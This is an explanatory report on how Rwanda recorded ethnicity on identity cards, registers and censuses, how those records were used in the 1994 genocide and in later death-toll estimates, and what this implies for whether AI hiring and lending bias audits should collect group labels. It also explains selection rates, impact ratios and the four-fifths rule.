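# Rwanda's removal of ethnicity from its census and the case for or against group labels in AI bias audits

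## Group labels in censuses, identity cards and bias audits

Rwanda held a census in August 2002, its first since the genocide of 1994, and the census takers did not ask people their ethnicity. Most Rwandans count as Hutu, a minority as Tutsi and roughly one in a hundred as Twa; all three groups speak Kinyarwanda. Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists in the government, the army and the militias organised the killing of hundreds of thousands of people, most of them Tutsi, and killers at roadblocks read their victims' ethnicity off identity cards. The government that took power that July later adopted a policy of ethnic non-recognition, under which the state neither records ethnic categories nor uses them officially.

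People who build and check AI systems face a similar choice about whether to use group labels. Employers use software to rank job applicants and lenders use it to score borrowers, and many countries forbid both to discriminate by protected attributes such as ethnicity, race or sex. A label is a person's recorded value for one of these attributes, whether the person reported it, an official assigned it or a statistician inferred it from other data. Developers without labels cannot sort people by them or have them stolen, but they also cannot count how many people from each group their system rejected. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, found that almost all proposed methods for detecting discrimination by algorithms need labels, which the organisations running those algorithms mostly lack. Keeping labels from developers and auditors may therefore protect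 people or hide discrimination against them. Rwanda is an obvious case to consider, because labels there helped killers find their victims. How far that case applies to AI audits depends partly on what kind of record held the label.

### Four kinds of record

| Record | Who holds it | Can someone trace it to a person? | Must people supply the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label on a card that a person must carry | The person, who has to show it on demand | Yes, on the spot | Yes |
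| Label in a named register | The office that keeps the register | Yes, by looking up the name | Usually, if the state keeps it |
| Anonymous census table | The statistics office, then the public | Not normally, though very small counts can give people away | Usually, since answering a census is a legal duty |
| Label in an audit dataset | An employer, a software vendor or an auditor | Yes, while a name or code links the label to an application | Usually not |

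An identity card that records group membership shows the holder's group to anyone with the power to stop people in the street, without any need for other records. A named register, such as a local population register or a personnel file, is harder to consult at a roadblock, but whoever controls the office that keeps it can use it to list everyone in a group, often with their addresses.

Census tables are much safer than either, but even an anonymous table starts as forms about particular people. Under the Commission Nationale du Recensement's *Manual of Instructions for Census Enumerators* (2002), each enumerator in Rwanda covered about 250 households, wrote a number on the front wall of each dwelling and filled in the questionnaires personally. The questionnaire for barracks, prisons and other collective households asked for each person's name, according to the National Institute of Statistics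 of Rwanda's *General Census of Population and Housing 2002*. Anyone who refused to answer, or answered falsely, risked prosecution. Enumerators had orders not to accept "do not know", and if they never found a household at home, they took the answers from neighbours. They recorded sex, a protected attribute, by sight and asked only when in doubt about a small child, so officials assigned most of the sex labels in the 2002 census.

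The decree that set up the census did, however, require confidentiality. Staff who broke it faced prosecution, and the services keeping the forms could not pass on individual answers about private life. The anonymity of a census table depends on such rules because, until officials destroy the forms or remove the names, the census office holds a named register as well as the tables.

An audit dataset has a row for each applicant, with the group label in one column and the system's decision in another, because an auditor has to match the two before counting anything. The auditor does not need names to do this. *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, 2024), a guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil-liberties organisation, describes several ways to weaken the link between labels and individuals: replacing names with codes, giving the labels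 to a separate team, deleting the labels early, and keeping only totals. Andrus and Villeneuve were less confident in such measures. They wrote that most efforts to collect demographic data will at some point link it to individuals, because methods for testing fairness under strict privacy limits were still experimental.

Applicants can usually decline to give a label, and many do, so audit datasets have gaps that a compulsory census is designed to avoid. Auditors can fill these gaps by having people assign labels from photographs or text, or by inferring labels statistically, for instance from surnames. According to Andrus and Villeneuve, self-reported labels are probably the most accurate but also the sparsest, while assigned and inferred labels are more complete but less accurate, and the people labelled may never know that these labels exist. American hiring guidance lets an employer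 keep a log of applicants' apparent race and sex. But New York City does not accept inferred labels in the audits it requires of automated hiring tools, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). Auditors must instead report how many people are in an unknown category.

### What a bias audit measures

A bias audit tests whether a system's decisions or errors differ between groups. The simplest version compares decisions with two calculations. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the system advances or approves. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the selection rate of the most-selected group.

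Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and a screening program advances 500 of them. Of the applicants, 200 belong to group A and 800 to group B.

| | Group A advanced | Group B advanced | Total advanced | Impact ratio for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 100 of 200 (50%) | 400 of 800 (50%) | 500 | 1.00 |
| Case 2 | 60 of 200 (30%) | 440 of 800 (55%) | 500 | about 0.55 |

An employer who knows only that the program advanced 500 of 1,000 applicants cannot tell which case has occurred. Knowing that 200 applicants belong to group A and 800 to group B does not help. If *a* and *b* are the two groups' selection rates, the employer knows only that 200*a* + 800*b* = 500. This is true if the program rejects everyone in group A and advances 62.5% of group B, but also if it advances everyone in group A and 37.5% of group B. To tell the cases apart, the employer needs a count of advanced applicants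 by group, which requires linking applicants' group labels to the program's decisions. A census table showing that group A makes up a fifth of the city's workforce would not provide that count.

The usual threshold for a worrying ratio comes from guidelines that American federal agencies adopted in 1978, among them the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against discrimination at work. The questions and answers in the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines* give the rule of thumb that a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate normally indicates adverse impact. In one example, an employer hires 48 of 80 white applicants (60%) and 12 of 40 Black applicants (30%). The ratio is 0.5, so the employer would ordinarily have to justify the procedure, for instance by showing that it predicts job performance.

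The four-fifths rule can mislead when the numbers are very small or very large. If an employer selects three of 20 men and one of 10 women, the ratio of the selection rates is 0.67, below the 0.8 threshold. But hiring one more woman would have put the women ahead, and the agencies would not act on numbers so small. In an EEOC example with very large numbers, a rule against hiring people with an arrest record disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic whites nationwide. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, and the ratio is about 0.94, well above the threshold. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the gap is statistically reliable and Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified.

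The agencies normally apply the four-fifths rule without a significance test because, they say, such a test often misses large, real differences in small samples. This report defines adverse impact more strictly, as an impact ratio below 0.8 that is also statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. Case 2 easily meets both conditions. If the program had picked its 500 people without regard to group, a gap of 25 percentage points in either direction would occur less than once in a billion tries. Even so, adverse impact is only grounds for a closer look. The agencies treat it as a first inference, which an employer can answer with evidence about the job, and they add that unlawful discrimination may exist whatever the ratio.

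The guidelines may be rescinded. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent a proposal to do so to the White House for review. Ogletree, an American employment-law firm, reported that the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. But New York City has written both measures into its own rule for automated hiring tools, and DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) describes the calculations as consistent with the federal ones.

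*NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), from AGORA's archive of AI laws, requires separate ratios for combinations such as Hispanic women or Black men, which the federal guidelines do not require. For tools that produce scores rather than yes-or-no decisions, auditors calculate the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. But the city's rule is weaker in that it sets no threshold. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.55 only has to publish the figure to comply with it, though other discrimination laws still apply.

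### Keeping the label from the model, and from the auditor

The obvious remedy for a biased program is to remove the protected attribute from its inputs, which computer scientists call "fairness through unawareness". This prevents the program from explicitly marking people down for belonging to a group, but it does not guarantee equal selection rates or equal treatment in any wider sense, because the remaining inputs usually include proxies, such as a surname or an address, that partly reveal the attribute.

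Case 2 can arise when the two groups tend to live in different areas. Suppose 150 of the 200 people in group A live in the east of the city, along with 100 of the 800 people in group B. The program has no group labels. It advances 20% of applicants from the east and 60% of applicants from elsewhere, regardless of group. From group A, it advances 30 of the 150 easterners and 30 of the other 50, a total of 60, which gives the 30% rate. From group B, it advances 20 of the 100 easterners and 420 of the other 700, a total of 440, which gives the 55% rate.

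This can happen without the developer intending it. Many screening programs learn from past decisions, and if managers used to pass over people from the east, the program will learn to treat an eastern address as a predictor of rejection. Proxies can also be less obvious than an address. Andrus and Villeneuve mention a résumé-screening tool that Amazon scrapped after it turned out to penalise experience with organisations such as "Women Who Code". They add that systems built on unawareness have often proved as discriminatory as whatever they replaced. A gap between groups may still be justified, for example if the job starts at five in the morning on the far side of the city and applicants from the east really do leave the job sooner. But nobody will ask the employer to explain the gap until someone finds it, which requires group labels.

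An employer can therefore leave a label out of a program's inputs and still give it to an auditor, though people often treat leaving it out of the inputs and withholding it from the auditor as the same thing, using phrases like "we don't use race data". Applicants state their race and sex on a separate form, and the program scores their applications without it. Once the decisions are final, an auditor uses a code to match forms to decisions, counts each group and reports the rates. The EEOC was already advising employers in 1979 to keep self-identification forms apart from applications, leave them out of hiring decisions and tell applicants about both practices. The hiring-software company pymetrics later had its algorithm audited with applicants' self-reported labels.

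Some tests don't need individual labels. In the arrest-record example, the agencies needed only national statistics, because the rule was explicit and someone had already tabulated how many people in each group it would exclude. National statistics would also work for testing a requirement of two years' experience. They work badly for a program that combines dozens of inputs into a score, because no statistics office publishes how many people in each group would pass.

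Employers and developers have their own reasons not to look for discrimination. Andrus and Villeneuve point out that a company exposes itself to legal liability if it discovers discrimination in its system and has no plan to fix it, so a lack of labels can benefit the company whether or not it protects applicants. American hiring rules are meant to remove that advantage. The EEOC (2024) tells employers to keep records of impact by race and sex. If an employer has not kept them and employs fewer people from a group than would be expected from the labour market, federal agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records.

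The same regulation requires employers to make sure that nobody misuses the records. That concern is serious because anyone who obtains both an auditor's file and the list matching its codes to names has a register of each person's name and group. Andrus and Villeneuve warn that labels gathered to test for unfairness can themselves become a basis for discrimination and, in the worst cases, for state violence.

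## How Rwanda recorded ethnicity and how the records were used in 1994

Before the 1994 genocide, Rwanda recorded ethnicity on the identity cards that adults carried, in registers kept by local government offices, and in the national censuses of 1978 and 1991. The killers relied heavily on the cards, less visibly on the registers, and apparently not at all on the censuses. They also identified many people without records.

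### Belgian registration

"Tutsi" seems at first to have meant a person rich in cattle, and "Hutu" a follower of someone more powerful, according to the *History* chapter of *Leave None to Tell the Story* (1999), the historian Alison Des Forges's report on the genocide for Human Rights Watch. By 1900 "Tutsi" was coming to mean the ruling elite and "Hutu" everyone else, though people could still move between the groups as their fortunes changed.

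Belgium took over Rwanda from Germany after the First World War. Its administrators believed Tutsi were a superior race and reserved official posts and higher education for them, so they had to decide who was Tutsi. They could identify only some people by appearance, and tracing genealogies took too long. In the 1930s they therefore registered the whole population and asked each person to declare a group. About 15% declared themselves Tutsi, 84% Hutu and 1% Twa. Officials entered the answers in records at local government offices and on identity papers that adults had to carry.

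*Le papier conjure-t-il la menace ?* (Piton, 2019), a history of Rwanda's identity papers, dates the first ones to 1930, while Kwibuka, the country's genocide commemoration website, gives 1932. Belgian officials first considered making people wear metal identity bracelets, backed by a huge register of fingerprints, but settled on booklets like those in the Belgian Congo. The booklets had a space for "tribe", which a new model in 1944 changed to "race". Piton cautions that the Belgians created the system mainly to control the population more closely for taxation and the courts, rather than to record race, which was one entry among several.

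Human Rights Watch argues that writing the labels down made the groups more rigid, although some Hutu still managed to become Tutsi when they saw the advantages. In 1956 the High Council, a national body with few Hutu members, asked for the labels to be removed, and a year later the king, Mutara Rudahigwa, proposed recording occupations instead. He complained that the labels rested only on people's own declarations, and that many Hutu called themselves Tutsi while many impoverished Tutsi no longer dared to.

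In the Bahutu Manifesto of March 1957, nine Hutu, nearly all from a small seminary-educated elite, opposed removing the ethnic labels, at least for the time being. They accused Tutsi of monopolising power and argued that removing the labels would hide the favouritism and prevent statistics from establishing the facts. An auditor who asks an employer for applicants' ethnicity makes much the same argument today. The nine also had some reason to distrust their opponents' motives. Mayersen reads the High Council's wish to play down the groups as an attempt by the ruling elite to keep its power. The labels stayed, partly because some Belgian administrators wanted them for their own statistics.

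### Labels after independence

Hutu politicians won power between 1959 and 1961, with Belgian help, and Rwanda became independent in 1962. They had defended the labels as a way of exposing discrimination against Hutu, but in government they used the labels to discriminate against Tutsi in education and employment. By 1967, according to Human Rights Watch, about 20,000 Tutsi had died in attacks and more than 300,000 people had fled abroad.

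A 1964 law made identity cards compulsory, and a 1981 law, still in force in 1994, required every Rwandan over sixteen to carry one. The card showed the holder's ethnicity under the photograph. Communes, the local government districts, issued the cards and kept a file card on each resident, along with registers of births, deaths and marriages. Officials called the file card a *fiche de recensement*, or census card, but it was part of the local register and existed years before the first national census. Anyone who moved to another commune had to report to both communes' offices and get a new identity card.

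In the birth registers that Piton examined, the column for the child's clan came to hold "Hutu", "Tutsi" or "Twa" instead during the 1970s. In one register for 1976 to 1978, someone had crossed out the printed heading "family" and written "ethnicity" in pen. By the 1980s the registers had separate columns for the ethnicity of the child, the mother and the father.

General Juvénal Habyarimana, who seized power in 1973, extended quotas under a policy his government called "balance". Each ethnic group and region was supposed to get secondary-school and university places, public jobs and some private jobs in proportion to its share of the population. Each pupil had a file that recorded their ethnicity and moved with them through school. In 1986 the education ministry complained that Tutsi had exceeded their quota of secondary-school places almost every year, and considered reducing their share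 for five or ten years to compensate.

Population totals could harm Tutsi without identifying anyone. The official count of Tutsi set the limit on how many a school could admit, so a lower count meant fewer places for them. The label in each pupil's file determined who counted towards the limit.

The quotas also gave Tutsi a strong reason to change their labels. In 1978 the education minister wrote to head teachers about pupils who were listed as Tutsi one year and Hutu the next. The minister complained that communal offices were tearing up file cards and writing new ones to suit the people concerned. The government tried to reverse such changes by investigating family trees. In 1987 the prefect in charge of Gitarama province received an order to seize the papers of everyone descended from one civil servant's grandfather and issue new ones with the Tutsi label.

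In October 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel force drawn mainly from Tutsi refugees, invaded from Uganda. Six weeks later Habyarimana announced a new identity card without ethnicity. He presented this as a security measure, saying the enemy had taken advantage of cards that were easy to forge. *Kangura*, an extremist newspaper, objected that only Tutsi would benefit, because they wanted to hide among Hutu. The government had still not issued the new cards when the genocide began.

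### The censuses of 1978 and 1991

Rwanda recorded ethnicity in its two general censuses before 2002, but not in the 2002 census. *Contested Counting* (McDoom 2020) reports that the 1978 census counted 467,587 Tutsi, or 9.8% of Rwandan citizens. The August 1991 census counted 597,459 Tutsi, or 8.4% of about 7.1 million citizens. Nearly all the rest were Hutu.

Enumerators in the 1991 census had to accept what people told them because the central government did not allow them to ask for identity cards, Verpoorten (2020) notes in *How Many Died in Rwanda?*. Local officials compiling the communes' own population figures could ask for the cards. A Tutsi family could therefore tell a census enumerator that it was Hutu without showing a forged card. It had good reason to do so, because after the RPF's invasion the government had imprisoned some 13,000 people, many of them Tutsi whom it accused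 of helping the rebels, and had released the last of them only four months before the census.

### Cards, lists and neighbours in 1994

On 6 April 1994 rocket fire brought down the plane carrying Habyarimana, and the killing of Tutsi began almost at once. Officials had been gathering names for some time. In September and October 1992, according to Human Rights Watch, prefects secretly ordered the burgomasters, who headed the communes, to list people who had left the country in secret and to remove their registration cards from the usual files. The orders are direct evidence that officials used the local register to single people out, although they were looking for suspected rebels, not every Tutsi. Other lists named prominent opponents of the regime, both Hutu and Tutsi.

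Gendarmes in Gikondo, a district of Kigali, rounded up people in the neighbourhood, took the adults' identity cards at a church and compared them with the names on a list. Militiamen then killed the people in the church with machetes and clubs over several hours. Brent Beardsley, a UN officer who arrived that afternoon, gave this account to the UN's tribunal for Rwanda in 2004, based on what two military observers and a priest at the church had told him. Spanish forensic doctors who visited later in 1994 found partly burnt documents, all belonging to Tutsi, on the altar of a chapel there.

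Most card checks took place at roadblocks, which stood on tracks as well as main roads, often only a few hundred metres apart. The people guarding them demanded each traveller's card and killed many of those whose cards identified them as Tutsi. Officials directed them. In May, Tharcisse Renzaho, the prefect of Kigali, listed on state radio the papers that travellers had to show, including identity cards, travel passes and, for people staying in the city, residence permits.

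Responsible Data's *Dangerous Data* (2016), an article urging organisations to collect less sensitive information, describes the cards as "an effective death sentence" for some people. Destexhe, in *Rwanda and Genocide in the Twentieth Century*, compares them to a signed death warrant, because physical stereotypes were often misleading and a card could settle whether someone was Tutsi. Survivors' testimony supports this view. Killers took one Tutsi woman, who had obtained a Hutu card in 1979, to the edge of a pit four times, and each time they let her go after seeing the card. A hotel worker in the southern town of Butare survived after altering the crossings-out on his card so that he appeared to be Hutu. He said this worked only because he came from elsewhere and nobody in Butare knew him.

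The authorities did not fully trust the cards. On 15 April the council of Ruhengeri, a northern prefecture, decided that checking them was not enough because the enemy had stolen some. In May another official told roadblock guards to be wary of any card issued after 6 April. Communes near Kigali had marked some genuine cards "RP", for *registre de la population*. Some guards thought this stood for the RPF, and some of the cardholders died as a result.

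Killers therefore also judged people by their height, noses and skin colour, searched their clothes, asked where they came from and questioned their travelling companions. The extremist radio station RTLM encouraged listeners to identify enemies by their height and faces, but also broadcast a warning that Hutu would end up killing one another if they took every thin person with a small nose for a Tutsi. Some guards did kill Hutu by mistake. One witness told Human Rights Watch that the victims included relatives of Renzaho.

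RTLM advised guards who doubted someone's Hutu card to check with the local councillor or the burgomaster, who had the registers and knew the residents personally. A list of leading suspects that Rwanda's justice ministry published in 1999 included 78 of the 139 burgomasters in office when the genocide began. Many of the people accused of organising the killing thus had these files in their offices, though this does not prove that they searched them for Tutsi.

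Neighbours could also expose someone with a Hutu card as Tutsi. Piton retells the political scientist Timothy Longman's account of Claudette, a young woman who had got into secondary school with such a card. In April 1994 rumours spread that her family was not Hutu. A delegation went to her father's home region and learned that people there had known her grandfather as a Tutsi before he moved away. Killers then murdered her grandfather and father, while Claudette survived by hiding in a convent.

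Where Tutsi had gathered in large numbers, attackers could attack the whole crowd without reading each person's identity card. On 27 April a local official asked for police reinforcements against "a large number of Tutsi at Karama", who were fighting back, according to a letter that Human Rights Watch reproduces. The letter does not explain how the official knew that they were Tutsi.

Piton's evidence on distrust of the cards comes largely from radio transcripts, so it is better evidence of officials' instructions than of what guards did at each roadblock. Much of it also dates from May and June, after most of the large massacres. Guards kept demanding the cards throughout, so the evidence of distrust does not mean that the cards mattered little.

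Piton describes no case in which killers used the forms or results of the 1978 or 1991 census to find anyone. The communes had better information about who lived where.

### What would have changed without the labels

On 18 June 1994, Renzaho said on the radio that striking the ethnic entries from identity cards would be useless because officials could consult the population registers. The RPF's advance had left officials unable to reach some registers, but he thought that Rwandans knew their neighbours well enough to do without the registers. Renzaho had an obvious motive for dismissing a reform that the RPF supported, but he ran the capital's administration and knew what information it had.

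Unlabelled cards would probably have helped Tutsi who were far from home, like the hotel worker in Butare. It is hard to judge how much they would have helped from the stories of people who survived with Hutu cards. Those cards protected their holders by serving as evidence that they were not Tutsi, which an unlabelled card could not have done. Guards would have had to rely more on appearance and questioning. They would probably have missed some Tutsi whom the cards exposed, but they might also have killed more Hutu by mistake, along with some Tutsi whom forged cards saved.

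The change would have made less difference in people's home communes. Habyarimana's 1990 proposal would have removed the labels from identity cards but left them in the registers. Even if they had been removed from the registers too, the local officials who supplied the information would still have known people's ethnicity. The lowest-ranking of these officials, the *nyumbakumi*, was responsible for just ten households and normally knew everyone in them.

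Removing the labels earlier might have mattered more. If the Belgians had dropped them in 1957, later governments would have found it much harder to run ethnic quotas or to order a family's papers changed back to Tutsi. A generation of Rwandans would also have grown up without official reminders of their group. *Kwibuka 30, Panel 3*, an exhibition text from the Center for Holocaust and Genocide Studies at Ramapo College in New Jersey, argues that ethnic cards do not automatically lead to genocide, but they help killers identify victims and lead people to expect sharp divisions between groups. However, nobody can test what would have happened without the cards, and the Hutu politicians of 1957 already had a grievance that did not depend on paperwork.

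### Counting the dead with the same labels

Researchers have since used the ethnic counts to estimate how many Tutsi died. They take the number of Tutsi in Rwanda at some date before the genocide, add the growth expected by 1994 and subtract the survivors:

deaths = *N* × (1 + *g*)^*t* − *S*

Here *N* is the earlier count of Tutsi, *g* the yearly growth rate, *t* the number of years between the count and the genocide, and *S* the number of survivors. Verpoorten illustrates the method with the 1991 census. About 597,500 Tutsi, growing by 2.5% a year for 2.96 years, would have become 643,000 by the end of July 1994. Subtracting 150,000 survivors leaves 493,000 dead. Human Rights Watch's *Numbers*, another chapter of the 1999 report, started from a projection of 657,000 and estimated 507,000 dead, about 77% of the Tutsi population.

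The main objection is that the 1991 census counted too few Tutsi. Critics suspected the government of lowering the figure to keep quotas for Tutsi small, but in 1999 Human Rights Watch found no documents to support this. It accepted that an unknown number of Tutsi had registered as Hutu to avoid discrimination.

Verpoorten and McDoom later checked the census against the communes' own figures. Tutsi made up 10.6% of the population in the communes' figures for 1987, but 8.4% in the 1991 census. The gap varied widely by prefecture. In Butare the communes' figure was 18.3% and the census figure 17.3%, while in neighbouring Gikongoro the communes' figure was 20.4% and the census figure only 12.8%. When McDoom compared the two sources for Ruhengeri in the same year, 1991, the total populations agreed to within 1%, but the census had about 14% fewer Tutsi and 9% fewer Twa.

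McDoom takes the missing Twa as a sign that people were misreporting their ethnicity to enumerators, since a government worried about Tutsi in schools and public jobs had no obvious reason to lower the Twa count. This is suggestive but not conclusive, especially as very few Tutsi lived in Ruhengeri.

Both researchers prefer the communes' figures because local officials knew the families they were counting, which made it hard for a Tutsi household to pass as Hutu. That accuracy also made the local register more dangerous to Tutsi. The register was still imperfect, as the complaints about torn-up file cards show, and Verpoorten treats 10.6% as a minimum. Applying that share to the whole population raises the estimated number of Tutsi there would have been in July 1994 without the genocide from 643,000 to about 812,000.

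The number of survivors is just as uncertain. The figure of 150,000 combines a count of 105,000 in refugee camps with rough guesses for people elsewhere, including in neighbouring countries. A Rwandan government survey in 2006 found 309,000 survivors, but its broad definition could include Hutu widows and widowers of Tutsi. McDoom largely accepts the survey and subtracts only the widows and widowers to get a lower limit. Verpoorten suspects that the prospect of financial support inflated the count. She assumes at most 250,000 survivors, partly because local studies found that only about a quarter of Tutsi survived in three of the prefectures where they were most numerous.

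| Estimate | Tutsi before the genocide | Survivors | Tutsi killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch | 657,000 | 150,000 | 507,000 |
| McDoom | about 800,000 | 278,000–309,000 | 491,000–522,000 |
| Verpoorten | 812,000 | 150,000–250,000 | 562,000–662,000 |

McDoom's estimate of Tutsi deaths is close to that of Human Rights Watch because McDoom starts with about 143,000 more Tutsi but also subtracts between 128,000 and 159,000 more survivors. Verpoorten's estimate is higher because she starts with the larger population but subtracts fewer survivors than McDoom does.

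Other published estimates vary much more. The political scientists Christian Davenport and Allan Stam have estimated that between 206,000 and 376,000 Tutsi died. They assumed that 506,000 Tutsi lived in Rwanda in April 1994, a figure they projected from a 1952 colonial count after allowing for refugees. But the 1991 census counted over 90,000 more Tutsi than that, and was probably too low itself. At the other extreme, a Rwandan government count in 2000 implies slightly more than a million Tutsi dead. McDoom points out that if both this count and the 2006 survey of survivors were correct, Tutsi would have made up nearly 18% of the population before the genocide. That is a larger share than in the colonial counts, which were taken before hundreds of thousands of refugees fled.

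These calculations do not cover Hutu victims, for whom the evidence is much poorer. The UN consultant Robert Gersony estimated in 1994 that the RPF had killed between 25,000 and 45,000 people from April to August, and Hutu extremists also murdered Hutu who opposed them. Davenport and Stam have suggested that more Hutu than Tutsi may have died, which would cast doubt on the usual description of the violence as a genocide against Tutsi. Because officials had counted Tutsi before 1994, McDoom and Verpoorten could challenge Davenport and Stam's figures for Tutsi deaths, and McDoom could also challenge the government's.

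## What Rwanda stopped recording, and what it still records

Rwanda has not published a count of Hutu, Tutsi and Twa since the 1991 census. In the August 2002 census, enumerators asked roughly thirty questions about each member of a private household. They did not ask about ethnicity, but the answers to some questions could still suggest it.

### The 2002 questionnaire

IPUMS's *Rwanda 2002 Enumeration Form* (2002), an English version of the census questionnaire, contains no questions about ethnicity or clan. IPUMS is an archive of census data at the University of Minnesota. Enumerators recorded each person's name, date of birth, nationality and any second citizenship, district or country of birth, previous place of residence, languages, religion and disabilities. The possible causes of a disability included war, landmines and "genocide". Enumerators also asked about schooling, work, marriage,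 births, recent deaths, the house and what the household owned.

The IPUMS list of variables from Rwanda's 2002 census, which follows the order of the questionnaire, goes from previous residence to language, religion and disability, with nothing on ethnicity between them. IHSN's *IIIème Recensement Général de la Population et de l'Habitat, 16-30 août 2002* (2025), an entry in an international survey catalogue, lists "Ethnicity and Language Variables" among the census's topics. But IPUMS uses the same headings for data from many countries, and Rwanda's question about languages is enough to explain this one.

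Some of the answers were still proxies for ethnicity. A Rwandan who was born in Uganda in 1970, spoke English and had moved to Rwanda eight years before the census probably came from a family of Tutsi refugees, many of whom returned after the RPF won the war in 1994. Language alone revealed little, since all three groups speak Kinyarwanda. A foreign birthplace was a weaker clue for young children, because large numbers of Hutu fled to neighbouring countries in 1994 and some had children there.

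The code for genocide was a stronger clue. The Commission Nationale du Recensement instructed enumerators to enter "genocide" for anyone disabled by bullets who had suffered harassment because of their "race" or political opinion. Most of these people were probably Tutsi, but the political opinion criterion also included Hutu who had opposed the killing. To apply the rule, an enumerator needed to know why someone had been targeted, which could mean discussing the person's ethnicity even though the form no longer had a space for it.

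Answering the census was compulsory, but enumerators were not to argue with anyone who refused to give a religion. They circled 9, the code also used for people with no religion. Rwanda could have made an ethnicity question optional in the same way, preferably with a separate code for refusals. The legal duty to answer therefore does not by itself explain why the government left the question out.

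The National Census Commission's *Census Questionnaire (collective household)* (2002), used for prisons, barracks and other collective households, had no questions on language, religion or disability, but it had spaces for names and birthplaces. At the time, Rwandan prisons held about 100,000 people accused of taking part in the genocide. The legal notice on the form prohibited officials from using the answers for "tax control or economic repression". This limited repurposing, which is the use of data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for.

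Researchers work with a safer version of the data. According to IHSN, IPUMS offers a sample of 843,392 people without their names, and its usual precautions include swapping some records between districts so that users cannot be sure they have identified a particular person.

### From identity cards to speech

Efforts to stop recording ethnicity began with the identity card. In the Arusha peace agreement of August 1993, Habyarimana's government and the RPF agreed to remove ethnicity from official documents, but the genocide began before anyone had done so. Rwanda removed ethnicity from its census years later, after passing a law against divisive speech and before adopting a new constitution.

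| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 1993 | The government and the RPF agree to remove ethnicity from official documents |
| Mid-1990s | The post-genocide government issues identity cards without ethnicity |
| December 2001 | Parliament's law on discrimination and "divisionism" takes effect |
| August 2002 | Enumerators conduct the first census without an ethnicity question |
| June 2003 | The new constitution takes effect |
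| July 2008 | Rwanda adopts its first separate law on "genocide ideology", which it replaces in 2013 and 2018 |
| August 2012 and August 2022 | Rwanda holds further censuses and again publishes no ethnic counts |

The 2001 law made it a crime to discriminate by ethnicity. It also created an offence, translated as "divisionism" or "sectarianism", that covers speech, writing or actions that divide people or are likely to cause conflict among them. The 2003 constitution committed the state to eradicating ethnic divisions, made spreading them punishable and banned political parties based on an ethnic group. Under the 2008 law, "genocide ideology" could consist of mocking people or laughing at their misfortune as well as inciting hatred, and it carried 10 to 25 years in prison. The 2013 version narrowed the definition and reduced the maximum sentence to nine years.

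Rwanda removed the census question as part of a policy that also made ethnicity risky to discuss. *Rwanda*, a 2021 briefing by Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board, cites the researcher Gretchen Baldwin on a taboo against explicitly placing individuals in an ethnic group. It also cites an American broadcaster's report that asking whether someone is Hutu or Tutsi is illegal. That goes further than the wording of the laws, which punish division and hatred but don't ban the words "Hutu" and "Tutsi". Officials constantly refer to "the genocide against the Tutsi", the term the constitution has used since 2008.

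But the offences are vague enough that people cannot easily tell what is safe to say. In January 2010 the opposition politician Victoire Ingabire asked in a speech at the national genocide memorial why it did not also commemorate Hutu victims. Rwandan courts eventually sentenced her to 15 years in prison for offences that included playing down the genocide and conspiring against the government. In 2017 the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights ruled that Rwanda had violated her freedom of expression.

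A researcher who wanted to replace the missing statistics with a private survey would have to ask strangers for their ethnicity under the same laws, which restrict what people say about it. That difficulty comes from the laws rather than the missing census question, and Rwanda could have removed ethnicity from its identity cards and censuses without passing them.

### The reasons for leaving ethnicity out

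According to the political scientist Filip Reyntjens, the RPF, which still governs Rwanda, holds that Hutu and Tutsi were categories of "wealth and status" before colonial rule, not ethnic labels. On this view, colonial officials turned a social difference into an ethnic one, partly by writing it down, and the state can help undo the damage by ceasing to record it. The preamble to the 2003 constitution also appeals to national unity, citing Rwandans' common language and culture and their long shared history.

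The historical claim is only partly right, since "Tutsi" was already coming to mean the ruling elite, and "Hutu" everyone else, before Belgium took over. After sixty years of labelled identity cards and a genocide, the groups may not fade just because the state has stopped recording them.

The government had also abandoned ethnic quotas, so it no longer needed ethnic totals to ration school places. The enumerators' manual described the census as a way to plan schools, housing and health services.

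A more recent argument comes from data protection. In February 2026 the Institute of Legal Practice and Development (ILPD), a Rwandan law school, launched an issue of its *Rwanda Law Journal* with an article by Timothy Ayuo on the use of identity documents in the genocide, according to ILPD's *Legal scholars weigh in on Rwanda's transitional justice*. Kamanzi's *With Rwanda's New Digital ID, You Will Control Everything Anyone Sees* quotes the journal's argument that ethnicity on an identity card is "irrelevant and excessive" and so violates data minimisation, the principle of collecting only what a stated purpose requires.

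This is hard to dispute for identity cards, because a name, a photograph and a number can prove who the holder is without ethnicity. The article also calls for minimising the collection and use of ethnicity data in general. The principle is less decisive there, because what counts as excessive depends on the purpose. A bias audit needs group labels, but they don't have to appear on a card or be stored next to a name.

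### Survivors and the "historically marginalised"

The state still uses some categories that partly reveal ethnicity. In 1998 the government set up a fund to help needy genocide survivors with schooling, housing and medical care. To run it, officials had to decide who was a survivor and record whom they helped.

Most survivors are Tutsi, but the two groups are not the same. The government's 2006 survey of survivors used a definition that could include Hutu widows and widowers of Tutsi. Tutsi who grew up in exile and came to Rwanda after the genocide do not count as survivors under it. A survivor record therefore strongly suggests that a person is Tutsi, but the lack of one does not show that a person is Hutu.

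Court records can suggest that a family is Hutu. Rwanda's community courts, called *gacaca*, had tried nearly two million genocide cases by the time they closed in 2012, and most of the people they convicted were Hutu. Anyone who could search both sets of records by name could make a good guess at the ethnicity of many families, though some guesses would be wrong.

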